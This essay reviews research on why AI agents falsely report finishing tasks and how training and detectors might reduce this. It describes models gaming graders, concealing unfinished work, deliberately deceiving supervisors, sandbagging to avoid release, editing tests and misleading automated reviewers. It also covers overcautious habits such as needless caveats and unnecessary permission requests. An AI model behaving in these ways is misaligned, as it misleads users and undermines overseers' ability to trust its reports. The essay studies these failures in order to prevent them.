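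Wording can affect human judgments even when the facts don't change. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers checked a subset themselves and found that the crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of quality (0.68), though better answers may simply sound more assertive.

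In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rater with the same priorities might mark down "I only got through twenty of the contracts" because it resembles a refusal, and accept a false claim to have finished all forty. Their evidence that preference training itself makes models more assertive is preliminary and comes from one model, Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality.

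*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which can lead training to produce worse models. Grouping similar scores reduced reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend). If a reward model scores a triumphant closing message slightly higher than a plain one about the same work, training can amplify that preference, just as it can amplify a slight preference for hugs in stories.

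### OpenAI's explanation for o3

OpenAI's o3 sometimes falsely claimed to have had experiences, taken actions or finished tasks. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly attributes some of this kind of behaviour to reinforcement learning. A model may learn to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders because it gets a high reward when this works. OpenAI also warns in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that reasoning models may learn to lie about having completed a task.

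OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 on questions about images that it had removed. o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome, the rate of deception was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. GPT-5's lower rates came after OpenAI had rewarded it for admitting failure on impossible tasks.

That doesn't establish where o3's false claims came from. The two models differed in other ways, and rewarding honesty could reduce false claims even if o3 had learned them before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn some deception from deceptive text in the first stage of training. Honest text might also teach models to make false claims. People who write "I checked all forty" have usually done so, but a model that imitates them can write the same sentence without checking anything. Imitation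 seems to explain the invented experiences better than reward does, because they would do little to impress a grader.

### What happens when a model's beliefs about the grader change

A model trained on flawed rewards might learn particular phrases that score well, or it might learn to work out what the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the second possibility by changing what models believed about their graders. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

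For each version, the researchers trained two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

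Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, in a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, a copy of the model from late in training reasons that the grader will run tests, and that the tests will fail if it keeps the promise it plans to make. It calls its plan "explicit deception", then makes the promise, breaks it and doesn't tell the user.

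Before reading any documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed its behavior little, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. This is what one would expect if the model already assumed that the grader rewarded completion. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

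The researchers also tried harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, the models became more likely during training to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. Their preferences changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

The two copies of each version differed only in the documents they had read, so the gap between them is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. The growth in that gap is less certain evidence about training because it comes from one run of one model. The gap might also have grown because later versions were better at absorbing documents, though Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The tests were short, and none of the rates apply to the version of o3 that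 OpenAI released.

Explicit reasoning about graders is a less consistent sign. In tests designed to provoke such reasoning, Højmark and colleagues found it in 30 to 32% of transcripts from both the early and late versions. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had increased during some training aimed at improving abilities. Models may also do much of this reasoning without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unwritten reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5, one of the models that overclaimed in OverclaimBench. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

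### Other explanations for false reports

Training might fail to discourage false reports without favouring them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that doing a task and claiming to have done it may always have occurred together in training. If every example of a finished job ends with "all done", and no example shows an honest report of an unfinished job, a model could learn the phrase as the usual way to end, even if the claim earned no reward.

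In a related study, *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of agents on collective rewards and tested whether they would warn people about situations such as the sale of a product that could start fires. The agents mostly still recognised that the situations were wrong, but they reported to humans less often in two of three scenarios. One hypothesis in the paper is that training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside their group. In a whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell and then recovered to its earlier level, so the loss may not be permanent. Warning an outsider is also different from describing one's own unfinished work.

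Another possible cause, suggested by Smyth and colleagues, is giving one reward for a whole run. Suppose exactly three of the forty contracts lack the clause, and all three are among the twenty that the agent reads, which happens about 12% of the time if it picks the twenty at random. The grader sees the right answer and gives a reward of 1, and training strengthens everything the agent did, including its false statement that it read all forty. But an honest statement in the same run would also have earned 1. A single reward can therefore reinforce a false statement, but it doesn't favour that statement over a true one unless the grader reads it.

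Pressure to finish early could explain why agents leave work undone. In the opening example, reading all forty contracts would earn 1, so the false claim wouldn't be the best choice for an agent that could finish. Now suppose that training deducts 0.02 for each contract the agent reads, as a penalty for long runs:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reads forty and reports honestly | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
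| Reads twenty and claims forty | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| Reads twenty and says so | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |

The false claim now earns the highest reward. If the grader caught every false claim, making one would earn −0.4, and reading all forty would again earn the most. The penalty therefore makes the false claim the best option here only because the grader can miss it.

Greenblatt saw signs of pressure to finish early. Claude Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, and agents with a fixed budget used it as an excuse to stop. He suggests that training may have penalised length, or that long runs may have failed because they hit a limit. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) tested a bonus for using fewer rounds on agents that try to break into Linux systems. The bonus lowered success on unfamiliar tasks by 8 points after 1,000 training steps, and agents often tried familiar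 attacks before looking at the evidence. However, agents with and without the bonus did about equally well at their best points in training. The study didn't examine what agents reported, and an agent can stop early without making a false report.

Some false reports may come from a lack of ability. An agent that can't keep track of forty files will sometimes miscount them, and Greenblatt says of many of his cases that it isn't clear how much is misalignment and how much is incompetence. But a model that can't do the work can still report its failure honestly. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a small model failed a programming task in all three of its attempts, yet its reports were honest, though three attempts are far too few to estimate a rate. In OverclaimBench, where the models could have finished the reviews, some of the strongest models had the highest rates of misleading reports.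 Lack of ability could still contribute indirectly by giving a model more failures to misreport.

### How much of this is preference training?

Agents gain much of their capability outside preference training, usually from training in which a program grades their code by running tests. The program can reward code that only appears to work, as Wen and colleagues found with their two simple tests. It generally doesn't check the message to the user, so the score is the same whether or not that message is honest.

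For training to reward a false sentence directly, the grader has to read it:

| Grader | What it typically judges | Could it reward a false "all done"? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that runs tests | The code | Not directly |
| Reward model trained on people's choices | The response | Yes, if it can't check the claim |
| Language model that scores quality | The response, sometimes with a reference answer | Yes, if it can't check the claim |
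| Person with a few minutes | The response and perhaps some of the work | Yes, if they don't check the claim |

Only the reward model in this table clearly involves preference training. A person's judgments become preference training when a model learns from that person's choices between answers. A language model that scores one answer at a time, like the one that graded general chat for Olmo 3, doesn't compare answers, but it can miss the same things. Confident closing messages can also mislead language models, so replacing human raters with language models wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

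Greenblatt mainly blames false reports of success on the way companies grade tasks that are hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts of a task where a failure would be obvious and not saying so. He also suspects that models avoid testing their work from end to end because failed tests have lowered their reward. An automated grader could reinforce that avoidance even if the model's reports weren't part of the grade.

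The o3 results are evidence about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rather than about human preferences. OpenAI's explanation for o3 calls the graders "fallible" but doesn't identify them, and they could be people, models or badly written tests. So even if flawed rewards cause false reports, preference training may not be the main cause.

### Do habits from flawed rewards spread?

A grading program that never reads the final message can still contribute to false reports if the habits models learn from it spread to other behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this kind of spread in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, training models on overt reward hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. One interpretation is that the models had learned to treat the grader's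 approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

Højmark and colleagues' own experiment gives a more exact picture of one kind of spread. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks where a solution earned reward if it passed the tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then gave them the invented documents about coding style. These documents never mentioned test editing. The figures show how much more often a model used a style when it believed the grader preferred it, averaged over three rival parties:

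| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about pleasing graders, since a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it writes a loop. The effect on Kimi was much weaker. The documents were about OpenAI's graders and leaders, which may have less influence on a model from another company. Redwood had also judged that Kimi learned the hacking less thoroughly, which could also explain the difference.

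In this experiment, the effect spread from one coding behaviour to another. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result suggests that it can spread further, but not that every flawed reward has this effect. Editing tests is obvious cheating, and a model may learn something different from a grader that gives slightly higher scores to confident reports. Neither result shows that rewarding bad code leads to false work reports. Testing that would require asking the same models to describe unfinished jobs.

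### What remains correlation

For answers and short programs, Wen and colleagues changed the reward and saw misleading output change with it. The evidence about agents' work reports is weaker. Greenblatt saw the most overselling on tasks that were hard to grade, but those tasks were also long and difficult, so he couldn't tell which property mattered. o3's sensitivity to the grader increased during training, but so did its general ability. GPT-5 made fewer false claims than o3 after OpenAI changed its rewards, but OpenAI didn't hold everything else constant. For the models in OverclaimBench, rates of overclaiming can't be compared with the graders used in training, because the companies that make the commercial models don't publish enough about their rewards.

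Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one agent on the same long file reviews. The first copy's grader would see only the final report, and the second's would also check the transcript. The third copy would be rewarded only for the defects it found, whatever its report claimed. The researchers would then give all three copies new reviews and compare their reports on the ones they left unfinished. If only the first copy overclaimed much more than it did before training, the flawed reward would be the likely cause. If the third copy overclaimed as often as the first, overclaiming wouldn't require a reward for false claims, and imitation or pressure to finish early would become more plausible explanations.

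## Which changes in training reduce the problem?

Rewarding a model for admitting failure makes false reports less common on tasks like those in its training, but doesn't reliably reduce them on long jobs that the model could have finished. Rewards for accurate forecasts lower overconfidence, mostly by teaching an agent how often it fails. Researchers have also trained models on story preferences and story structure, but haven't shown that either kind of training makes endings less tidy.

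### Impossible tasks

OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the agent didn't have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool or made it return errors. A third group left out something essential, such as the image the user was asking about.

When browsing tools were broken, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. It also did much better than o3 on obstructed coding tasks and missing images. But these three tests closely resemble the three kinds of training task. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions from other researchers. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the questions it shouldn't answer, compared with 44% for o3.

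OpenAI also ran a monitor over the models' reasoning in a large sample of ordinary conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The drop suggests that the improvement wasn't confined to tests, although about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong in a separate check, and the two models differ in more than this training.

The GPT-5.6 models came out about a year later. By Smyth and colleagues' count, they misled the user in 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%) in OverclaimBench. The models had no obstacle to admit in those reviews. The result shows that whatever OpenAI did was not enough for this kind of work. The training may still have had some effect, but there is no GPT-5.6 without it to compare.

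OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also reports mixed results. When the company replayed ChatGPT conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in coding work inside the company, it sometimes overstated its success. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. In some tests with impossible tasks or unreliable tools, the model planned in its reasoning to disclose the problem, but then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer.

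### A separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to write a "confession" when asked, after it has given its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never changes the reward for the main answer. If the contracts agent has received a reward of 1 for falsely claiming to have read all forty contracts, it keeps that reward and can earn more by admitting that the claim was false.

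A confession grader can be fooled too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty can still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the task grader, so that cheating earns more on average. Confessing to the cheat is much easier than solving the task, because the model only has to point to what it did and the confession grader only has to check that. If the confession grader would believe a false denial half the time, an honest confession earns more on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time.

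OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of these failures. But the confessions improved under the same judge, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is the strongest result for the method, because it didn't depend on a better judge.

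Across a set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all answers, not of the bad ones. If a model misbehaved in 22% of its answers, for example, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess to one bad answer in five.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions should therefore help most when an agent notices a gap in its work but leaves it out of its report. They wouldn't reveal the gap if the agent had lost count of the contracts without realizing it.

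In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the training made little difference when the model had nothing to admit, but made it more likely to say plainly when it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was avoiding a score above 50%, which would have stopped its release.

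The method also leaves the original false report in place, so it helps a user only if somebody requests the confession and passes it on. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and it used relatively little data and computing power. A LessWrong discussion, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, questions whether the method will keep working as models improve. An admission is easy to check, but a confession that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the work itself, so a model that could predict which denials would pass the check might learn to make them.

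Asking a model for a self-report without training it to give one may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a structured record that the prompt requested alongside the main answer, and found that the record mirrored the answer instead of correcting it. Training the self-report could make the model's ordinary work worse, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026), because it changes the same weights that do that work. The paper instead trains an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

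### Rewarding reports that match the record

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for reporting its work truthfully. Many graders can't do this because they have no access to what the agent did. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent had to deliver audio clips. In two runs, it tried to deliver them before it had permission, and the tool call was rejected. The agent acknowledged the failure in one run and claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. Both replies earned full reward, because the automatically generated grader checked the final state and ignored the record of tool calls.

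*Signed RL Environments* offers a task that checks the agent's report against a recorded test run. Correct code must fail one of the 17 tests, and the agent earns the reward only if its report matches the run. This kind of reward suits claims that a program can verify, like "the tests failed" or "I opened forty files", but it can't determine whether the agent read the files carefully. The most important experiment would be to train an agent on many tasks of this kind and then examine its reports on new ones.

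The size of the reward matters as well. *Honesty Is a Race* trained small models to say whether a program was correct or buggy. "Correct" always earned b, with no check. "Buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program really failed. If the model's inputs work with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest answer earns more on average when

p × r > b

For example, if p is 0.7 and b is 1, r must be more than about 1.43. The same comparison applied to logic puzzles and to mathematics problems where the model could earn b by saying "I don't know". Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run that started with p × r / b above 1.

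Some runs that started slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at finding valid evidence, which raised p. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed. Checking the evidence therefore prevented some collapses that a bonus for honest-sounding answers could not.

This suggests starting with a generous reward for honesty and cutting it later. On the harder logic puzzles, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15%, and longer training raised them to 47% at most.

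### Letting agents search for a fix

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small open models, one at a time. These included lying under pressure, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty, but not false reports of completion.

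Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent would read earlier work, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and receive the model's scores on three to five tests. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

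Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat theirs on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. Similarly, in OpenAI's results, training on blocked tasks helped most on other blocked tasks. Developers who want honest work reports probably need to train on several kinds of unfinished work, including long jobs that the agent stopped too soon.

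The study did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters a great deal for false reports, because that later training may be what rewards them. The agents also needed monitoring, as the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of these, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

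### Rewarding accurate forecasts

For predictions of success, the reward can make honesty the best policy exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which adds a calibration term to the usual reward for being right:

reward = α × c + (1 − α) × [1 − (p − c)²]

Here c is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, p is the chance of success it stated, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on success. The squared term is the error that the Brier score averages. If the agent's true chance of success is a, this error is on average

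a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

The first part on the right doesn't depend on what the agent says. The second is zero when p equals a and positive otherwise, so whenever α is below 1, the agent earns the most by stating the true probability.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of repairing a program and α is 0.5. Its average reward is 0.545 if it reports 30% confidence, 0.50 if it reports 0% and 0.42 if it reports 80%.

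Too much weight on calibration can reward an agent for failing on purpose. With α at 0.2, an agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.692 on average if it tries and forecasts 30%, but 0.8 if it fails on purpose and forecasts 0%. With α at 0.5 or above, an agent that forecasts honestly never gains by lowering its own chance of success.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) used a reward of this kind for agents with tools. It also noted that correct and wrong answers can receive the same reward when both are given with zero confidence, which may make learning unstable. The paper's alternative always gives correct answers a higher reward than wrong ones and uses separate weights for their calibration terms. If those terms are squared errors, stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward only when the two weights are equal.

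*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks, using several versions of the reward. Averaged over all steps, the agents' stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while the true rate was about 6%. They still completed about a fifth of the tasks, so the training didn't reduce their ability.

For predictions made early in a task, training improved the Brier score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. An agent that always predicted the average success rate of 20.1% would have scored 0.161, so most of the improvement came from learning that average. On the half of the tasks where the agents were most confident, they succeeded about 35% of the time after training and 36% before, so the training would have given almost no help to a user deciding which tasks to delegate.

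None of these rewards applies to the contents of a plan, such as its fallbacks.

### Training on stories

If reward models score AI fiction above human fiction, one remedy is a reward model that judges fiction more accurately. *StoryAlign* tests reward models on 1,133 cases, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and several dedicated reward models did worse than guessing. The paper also introduces StoryReward, a reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The better of its two versions was right 75.0% of the time.

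The test cases cover coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, but don't measure endings separately. In about 30,000 of the training pairs, the preferred story was by a person and the rejected one was a model's rewrite, which sometimes changed only the ending. The rewriting model was told to add flaws, such as an ending that made the plot less coherent, so the reward model may have learned to spot flawed endings rather than to prefer the way people end stories.

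In 2025, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues proposed a form of preference training that favours rare but good outputs. This should make training less likely to amplify common endings. If a hug and a final parting are equally good but the model seldom writes the parting, the parting gets more weight in training. But rare endings aren't necessarily less tidy, and if a model usually wrote partings, the method would favour the hug.

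In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) came closest to rewarding a particular kind of ending, a resolved one. Their models rewrote the endings of very short stories after one event had changed. The reward came from a judge model that followed the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's five stages of narrative: a stable situation, a disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to deal with it, and a new stable situation. One version of the reward, "narrativity", rose with the number of stages the judge identified.

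In the paper's example, two classmates secretly hate each other. A human writer has them confront the problem, resolve their issues and become lifelong friends. The researchers consider a version in which the classmates never speak again, but find it hard to call that version desirable because it loses some of the original's narrativity.

These are the scores after training on the narrativity reward, from a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash:

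| | Narrativity before (1–5) | Narrativity after | Overall quality before (1–3) | Overall quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.35 | 4.73 | 2.08 | 2.55 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.55 | 4.89 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 4.33 | 4.90 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Human writers | 4.72 | – | 2.81 | – |

After training, all three models scored higher than the human writers on narrativity but lower on overall quality. The narrativity score covers whether a story reaches a new stable situation, not whether it gets there too soon or too neatly. That situation can be unhappy, so the training won't necessarily make stories more cheerful, but it could easily make them more complete, which is what critics of AI fiction complain about. The detailed plans in the 100-Endings study made stories harder for a model to predict, but they changed the prompt rather than the training.

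### The costs of overcorrection

A generous reward for disclosure can teach an agent to stop early and say so. In the earlier example, the agent loses 0.02 for each contract it reads, and the false claim earns the most, 0.3. If the developer doubles the reward for an honest partial report from 0.4 to 0.8, that report earns 0.4 after the deductions for reading, more than either the false claim or the full review. If the developer also cuts the deduction to 0.005 per contract, the full review earns the most, at 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the honest partial report and 0.6 for the false claim.

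Punishing a model for what it admits can lead it to submit empty solutions. In one *hacktrace* (2026) experiment, training on programming problems included a heavy penalty for cheating, based on the model's self-reports. After 120 training steps, 41% of its solutions to new problems were empty, and after 360 steps, 90% were. The paper suggests that the penalty on honest code had grown larger than the reward for passing the tests, though individual runs varied a lot. When the penalty was based on the paper's own cheating detector instead, 23% were empty after 360 steps. Confession training avoids this problem because an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

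Rewarding a model for finding faults can also teach it to report faults that don't exist. The program-checking experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* rewarded two code models for finding bugs. When p × r / b was 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before. When it was 3, one model called only 45% of correct programs correct, and the other only 52%.

Needless caveats are a milder version of the same mistake. If a grader penalizes every undisclosed gap but never an unnecessary warning, the safest report always includes a warning. A user who reads "I may have missed some contracts" after every review can't tell which reviews to repeat. *Failure-Transparent Agents* found that agents made fewer unsupported claims when they followed a structured reporting policy, and their responses mostly stayed useful. But every task in that test was blocked, so it couldn't show whether the policy also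 produces warnings about work that went well. Training and testing on finished jobs as well as unfinished ones would show this.

OpenAI already tracks a related habit, asking the user for permission the model doesn't need. Its GPT-5.4 system card lists unnecessary confirmations among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1, and the GPT-5.6 card treats them as a way of avoiding a task. Neither card attributes them to honesty training.

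In fiction, the likely overcorrection is a model that ends every story badly. Training could amplify a slight preference for the sisters' final parting, just as it can for hugs. Bleak stories can also still be tidy, as Gemini 3 Flash's show. The model should still write a tidy ending when a user asks for one.

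## How can a false claim of completion be caught?

The most reliable check is to compare the agent's claim with the final state of the work and the log of what the agent did. A model that judges the claim from the agent's answer alone is easy to mislead. When false claims are rare, even a fairly accurate detector raises more false alarms than correct ones.

### Scoring the work and the report separately

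An evaluation has to record separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it claimed to have finished, because a single score for the run can't show whether the report was true.

| | Agent claims completion | Agent doesn't claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | True success | Unreported success |
| Task not done | False success | Unclaimed failure |

Unclaimed failures include both honest admissions and reports that leave the gap out, so a careful evaluation would divide that cell again. The false-success rate is the share of unfinished tasks that the agent claims to have finished:

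false successes / (false successes + unclaimed failures)

A user who has just read "all done" needs a different figure, the share of such claims that are false. The two figures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and report every task they finish:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | 50 | 10 |
| False successes | 10 | 8 |
| False-success rate | 20% | 80% |
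| Share of completion claims that are false | 17% | 8% |

Agent A is more honest about its failures, but agent B's "all done" is more likely to be true.

Yang and colleagues propose a way to test the report score. An evaluator would grade three reports on the same finished work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. The task score should be the same for all three, and the report score should favour the accurate one. The hedged report is needed because a grader that only penalises false claims would reward an agent for claiming nothing. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one place it had added only the supporting code. An accurate report would list the six places with the tooltip and say that the seventh was unfinished.

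### False success in customer service

Laksh Advani measured the false-success rate in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The main data are 9,876 public runs in which eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, handled requests from simulated customers. After each run, a program compared the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 of the runs.

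Advani searched the agents' last messages for phrases used to claim completion, such as "successfully" and "all set", and phrases used to admit failure or hand off the task, such as "I cannot" and "transferred to a human". Advani classed a failed run as a false success if its last message contained only the first kind of phrase, an honest failure if it contained only the second, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

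| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The rate also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These labels depend on wording, so they can be wrong in both directions. If an agent processed a refund but failed another part of the request, "Your refund has been processed" would be true but would count as a false success. A message that only asked "shall I proceed?" would count as an honest failure, although the agent hadn't admitted failing. Human labels agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs, so such errors are probably not common enough to explain the high rates in airline and retail, although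 the sample left out the ambiguous runs.

The telecom result is harder to interpret. In that domain the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, and Advani suggests that this discourages false claims, but treats the explanation as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain, with 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also involve troubleshooting a device, where a customer can often see that the problem remains, while airline and retail tasks involve bookings and refunds. The search could also have missed claims that a phone was working again, since several of the claim phrases are about bookings, orders and refunds.

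A second set of data, from a simulation of email, payment and music apps called AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording because agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In 1,879 failed runs by GPT-4o and three other old models, the agents wrote "success" 1,425 times (75.8%). This isn't the rate for all failed runs, because it leaves out runs with no status and two agent designs that always wrote "success".

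### Can a model judge tell?

Advani then asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The score is again AUROC, which here measures how often a judge gives a false success a higher suspicion score than a true one (0.5 is chance). For example, a judge might give three false successes suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two true successes 0.5 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

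| | Customer service | Personal apps |
|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple classifier | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The simple classifiers rely on counts, without any understanding of the task. In customer service, the classifier counts words and pairs of words in the agent's closing message. In the personal apps, it counts actions and pairs of actions, such as repeatedly reading a payment history. Advani trained both on labelled runs and tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data.

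Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete than runs that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But confident language can't fully explain the judges' mistakes, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, the best result of all. Giving the judges the full task specification, a checklist or a warning that agents sometimes make false claims didn't raise any score above 0.65. The tool results contained evidence that the judges mostly failed to use.

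Every run in the personal apps test had failed, so AUROC there measured whether the judge rated the false successes as more suspicious than the honest failures. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure could give them all the same score and get 0.5, so the judges' 0.54 doesn't show that they were bad at detecting failure. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it could predict which failing agents would write "success", but not that it could find a false success among true ones.

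A milder problem with the 0.83 is that a classifier could score above chance by recognising claim phrases, without detecting whether the agent had done the work. By definition, every false success contained a claim phrase and no admission, while the true successes could contain anything. Advani checked for this by training on everything except the closing message, which lowered the score only from 0.934 to 0.924. But those scores appear to come from tests where the same task could occur in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents usually fail. A fairer test would compare false successes only with true successes that use the same phrases.

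The classifiers also don't transfer well between domains. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored 0.67 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. An agent could learn to avoid detection by changing its wording. When GPT-4o rewrote 50 honest closing messages as confident claims, the customer-service classifier classified ten of them differently.

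### When most runs are honest

In the customer-service data, 616 of the 9,876 runs were false successes, or about 6%. Suppose a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs. It raises 493 correct alarms and 926 false ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

493 / (493 + 926) ≈ 35%

The same detector looks very different when false claims are more or less common:

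| Share of runs with a false claim | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1.8%, as in Anthropic's review of internal use | 13% |
| 6.2%, as in the customer-service runs | 35% |
| 55%, as for misleading reports in OverclaimBench | 91% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining false claims. In the customer-service example, catching all 616 would raise the share of flagged claims that are actually false from 35% to only 40%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 73%.

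A detector can save work even if most of its flags are wrong. Someone who checked only the 1,419 flagged runs, about a seventh of the total, would find 80% of the false successes. But a system that automatically rejected every flagged run would reject almost two honest runs for each false success.

Base rates also undermine Advani's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same number of flags. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only 22% of the false successes in its set. The classifier may well be better, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

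### What each check can miss

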